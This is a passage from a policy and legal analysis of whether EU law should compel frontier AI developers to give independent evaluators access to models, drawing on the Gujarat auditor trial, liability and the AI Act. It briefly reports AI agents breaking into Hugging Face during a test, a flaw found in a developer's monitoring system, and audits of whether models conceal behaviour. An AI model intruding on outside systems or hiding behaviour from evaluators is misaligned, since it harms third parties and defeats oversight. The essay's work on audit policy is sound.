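The developer could argue that frontier AI is not a sector, because the same model may draft contracts and answer medical questions. Brundage and colleagues similarly contrast frontier AI with cars, aircraft and food, because companies are building it into many critical industries at once. The category's boundary also moves, because they count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing.

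The evaluator would answer that a sector depends on who makes a product, not on who uses it. REACH, which the Commission cites as an example of its rule, covers chemicals that end up in almost every manufactured product. The evaluator is also asking whether the model itself conceals dangerous behaviour, whichever industry uses it. Although the AI Act's computing threshold is crude, developers can use it to tell fairly clearly which models face extra duties.

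The evaluator has the better argument. The usual reasons for preferring sector laws are that lawmakers can name the data in advance and rely on a regulator that knows the industry. Both reasons apply to a small group of developers that the AI Office already supervises. But the condition would rule out a general right to inspect every company that uses AI, because hospitals and banks hold different data and answer to different authorities.

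### Why the market might fail

The simplest argument that the market fails here is that much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who have no dealings with its developer. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had no part in.

Suppose that an audit would cost a developer €3 million, including the delay to its release, and would reduce the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost outsiders €1 billion, so the audit would prevent €10 million of expected harm, for a net gain to society of €7 million. But if the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, the audit would save it just €1 million, and the developer would refuse it. The millions of people who might suffer from the accident cannot easily organize to pay for the audit themselves.

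Buyers cannot tell a safe model from one whose developer merely calls it safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay more for safety while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. They also worry that if only some companies undergo audits, those companies bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

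Auditors could correct both problems if people could trust them, but most auditors depend on the companies they judge. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposed third-party audits to check claims that developers cannot prove in public without revealing private data. It said audits would help only if auditors had strong incentives to report accurately and if failing an audit had real consequences.

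#### The scrutiny that already exists

The developer would reply that several private checks already serve this purpose. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they cause, the developer in the example would order the audit without an access law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that developers face a real threat of liability.

Liability has gaps, however. A victim of data theft may never learn which model the hacker used, and a large enough accident would bankrupt a developer before it had compensated every victim. Courts also have not settled how much care is reasonable, so a developer cannot tell how much testing would protect it from liability.

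Insurers could fill some of these gaps by requiring an inspection of the model before selling a policy. But according to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, hard to measure and potentially catastrophic. Audits could supply the information that insurers lack, so for now insurance depends on audits more than it replaces them. Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that their clients would never have to pay for.

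Customers are a stronger check, at least when they are large. A bank can refuse to buy a model that no independent expert has tested. Brundage and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid products without it. Pressure from buyers works best when a bad product hurts the person who bought it, as a faulty heater can. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer.

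The developer's best evidence comes from voluntary audits. METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system after OpenAI invited them in. Compulsion might make such audits less productive. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

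That is a serious drawback, but voluntary access fails when a developer prefers not to investigate something, as when OpenAI excluded causes in training from the Hugging Face investigation. The market-failure argument for compelled access is therefore fairly strong for harm to outsiders, but weaker for harm to buyers, because the largest buyers can insist on tests.

#### How much evidence a foreseeable failure needs

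The 2020 rule does not specify who must show that a market failure "can be foreseen", but the strategy that contains it gives a partial answer. In that strategy, the European Commission promised to assess each new law under its Better Regulation principles, which normally require an impact assessment for important proposals. The Commission would therefore have to show that a market failure can be foreseen, and the evaluator would only contribute evidence.

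EU courts have considered a similar question about uncertain health risks. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU feared that bacteria would develop resistance that would spread to people. The court held that lawmakers need not wait until a risk has fully materialised, but cannot act on a purely hypothetical one.

By that standard, the incidents of 2026 are probably enough to show a risk to outsiders. There is less evidence that the evaluator's inspection would reduce that risk. Nobody has yet compared different levels of outside access to a closed frontier model, so the Commission would have to argue from smaller models and other industries.

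### What happened to auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant originally chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

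The auditors had access, and the rules contained safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant operators all thought the system produced unreliable information.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

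- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants reported paying under the old rules;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

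The researchers also had some of those plants' readings repeated, without telling the auditors beforehand, to measure false reporting under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

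Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the drop was not simply the result of better auditors moving to the new system.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* expresses as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason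 to respond to accurate reports.

#### Access without independence

Auditors under both systems could visit the plants and take the same samples. The systems differed in who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. Under the old rules, many auditors apparently did not use their access, because an audit usually sold for less than it cost to take and analyse the samples. A law that gave auditors access to a developer's model but let the developer choose the auditor could fail in the same way.

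The trial has limits even for factories. Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not separate the effect of random assignment from that of higher pay or repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not test it separately. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Because every auditor had access, the trial cannot show what an independent auditor achieves without access.

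#### How far the trial applies to AI

The conflict of interest readily applies to AI and may be worse there. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so a firm could survive losing one client. An AI evaluator that upset one of the few frontier developers could lose much of its work. A small market might also make auditors more careful of their reputations, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because American rating agencies performed badly before the 2008 financial crisis in a very concentrated market.

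This remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. A second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading with the same method and compare it with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model conceals its behaviour. A regulator that paid evaluators for matching a second team's conclusion might reward them for making the same mistake as that team. It could still send a second team to check well-defined parts of an audit, such as whether the reported tests took place and gave the reported results. That team would need the same access as the first.

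Random assignment would also need changes. An evaluator may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, and yearly rotation would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients.

Politics may matter as much as the design of an audit system. Gujarat adopted the new system statewide in 2015, with software that assigns the auditors. 3ie, a research organisation that supported the trial, credits the adoption partly to the courts, which had ordered the audits, and to broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system did not work. In AI there is some agreement about payment. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But it is easier for a developer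 to agree to shared funding than to give up choosing its auditor.

### What competition law and the AI Act leave undone

The easiest condition for the evaluator to meet is that competition law cannot solve the problem. Even if its most plausible competition claim succeeded, the evaluator would have only an API that returns only text. Competition law protects competitors and customers, but the people most at risk from the model may be neither.

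Avin and colleagues note that developers who cooperate on safety may face antitrust concerns, for instance if they share information with competitors. Using an outside auditor avoids several of these concerns.

But an evaluator that loses under competition law does not necessarily need a right of its own. The developer would point out that the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint experts to examine a model, including its weights. If that public route worked, a second, private route to the same model would be hard to justify. This is probably the developer's best argument on any of the conditions.

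The evaluator would answer that it cannot start an inspection, and that the Commission's appointed experts cannot publish their findings. It could add that the Commission has not announced any inspections under this power. But the power took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure. A more modest reform would let qualified evaluators ask the Commission to inspect a model and require it to give reasons if it refused. Lawmakers who rejected that option would have to explain why it was not enough, because the EU Charter's proportionality test favours the less restrictive of two equally effective measures.

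### Necessity and the developer's interests

Lawmakers would also have to decide what access evaluators get. A law based on the experiments by Goyal and colleagues could give evaluators access to activations for deception audits, but it would need a separate justification for letting them fine-tune the model and a stronger one for giving them copies of the weights.

The developer's legitimate interests affect how auditors should get access more than whether they should get it. Trade-secret law permits disclosures required by statute, and controlled access reduces the risk of theft. User privacy is less of a concern for model activations than for deployment logs, if the evaluator writes its own prompts.

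A right to study specified internals under supervision, for a stated test, could therefore meet this condition, unlike a right to receive whatever an evaluator considers useful. Lawmakers might find the narrower right hard to draft, because methods change quickly and a statute that named particular layers or files would soon be out of date. They could state the right's purpose in the law and let the AI Office list the internals it covers.

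### Whether a public-interest purpose helps

The evaluator wants to protect the public and takes no money from the developer. In a competition case, this would probably count against the evaluator, because a body that publishes free reports looks less like a business harmed by the developer's refusal to give access.

Laws on research and safety count the same purpose in favour of access, as the Digital Services Act does for researchers and the EU's vehicle regulation does for independent testers. In *Sky Österreich*, the public's interest in news also justified giving broadcasters low-cost access to football footage for news reports.

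A public purpose therefore helps justify limiting the developer's rights, and it may lower the price of access. It doesn't show that the evaluator needs the weights, can keep them safe or knows how to interpret them. The vehicle regulation also requires suitable testing facilities, and a law on AI audits would need to require equivalent proof of competence.

It would also need a way to check the purpose, because anyone can claim to serve the public. Lundqvist's objection to open access applies here too, since a developer could fund a research institute to look inside a competitor's model. Sincere evaluators may also be biased. A group that has campaigned for years against frontier AI may want to find a dangerous model, even with no financial interest in finding one.

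Disclosure of funding would help with the first problem. For the second, Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators went further in a September 2026 letter, urging companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A second group with different funders could challenge a biased finding, but each additional group increases the risk of a leak.

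### A firm, a non-profit or a state appointee

Lawmakers could give the right of access to other kinds of auditor instead, and each has different weaknesses.

| | Paid commercial firm | Non-profit evaluator | State appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Answers to its client and to any professional body or registry that can remove it | Answers to its board and funders, and to readers of its published work | Answers to the authority, whose decisions courts can review |
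| Secrecy | Owes the developer secrecy under a contract | Has a contractual duty only if it signs an agreement, so a new law would have to impose one | Has a statutory duty, which for the Commission's experts continues after their work ends |
| Conflicts of interest | Wants the developer to hire it again | May need the developer's goodwill, or share its funders' opinions | May have worked for a developer, or face political pressure |

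A commercial firm is the easiest auditor to find, but the Gujarat results are a strong argument against letting the developer choose and pay it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI could face the same problem because the field has very few large clients.

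A state appointee has the clearest duty of secrecy and the strongest power behind it. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that no single institution should control the oversight of AI. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in who does the audits. Still, the small size of the AI Office's safety team supports their point about staffing.

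The non-profit has the least financial reason to please the developer, but METR's worries about future invitations suggest that it also needs a secure right of access. In return, it would have to accept enforceable secrecy duties and explain to an authority how it uses that access, which would make it more like a state appointee.

Lawmakers could combine the three by having an authority approve firms and non-profits, assign them to developers and pay them from a pool that all developers contribute to. The evaluator in the invented case could become an approved auditor, but it could no longer choose which model to test.

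### Whether the 2020 rule is the right test

There is a good argument that none of these conditions should apply to safety audits. The European Commission wrote its rule for companies that want to reuse each other's data, and the rule appears in the strategy next to a passage on sharing between businesses. The Commission listed sharing with governments in the public interest separately, and even that item was mainly about better policy and services. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)66* (2020) gives managing transport and improving official statistics as examples, and neither resembles a safety inspection.

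Safety inspection has a different and much older basis, the state's duty to protect people. A food inspector needs a legal power to enter a kitchen and must use it proportionately, but does not have to show that the market for data about kitchens has failed. On this view, a legislature that wants frontier models inspected can simply authorise it, as the EU did in the AI Act. Applying the 2020 conditions would give developers a defence that restaurants and factories do not have.

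The objection holds for inspectors but not for private evaluators. An inspector acts for the state, within limits that courts enforce. In *Colas Est* (2002), for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that French officials had violated construction companies' rights by seizing documents from their offices under a law that did not require a judge's permission. A private evaluator with its own right of access would choose its own targets and keep its findings, and no minister would have to answer for it if it chose badly. The developer might also face requests from a dozen such evaluators at once.

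That situation is closer to the one the Commission had in mind in 2020, when it was considering how far the law should force one private party to open its data to another. Although the evaluator wants the data for safety rather than profit, it makes sense to ask it to identify a market failure, show why other laws cannot fix the failure and accept limits that protect the developer. If the Commission appointed the evaluator to carry out an inspection instead, the market-failure condition would no longer apply, and the developer could challenge only the inspection's legal basis and proportionality.
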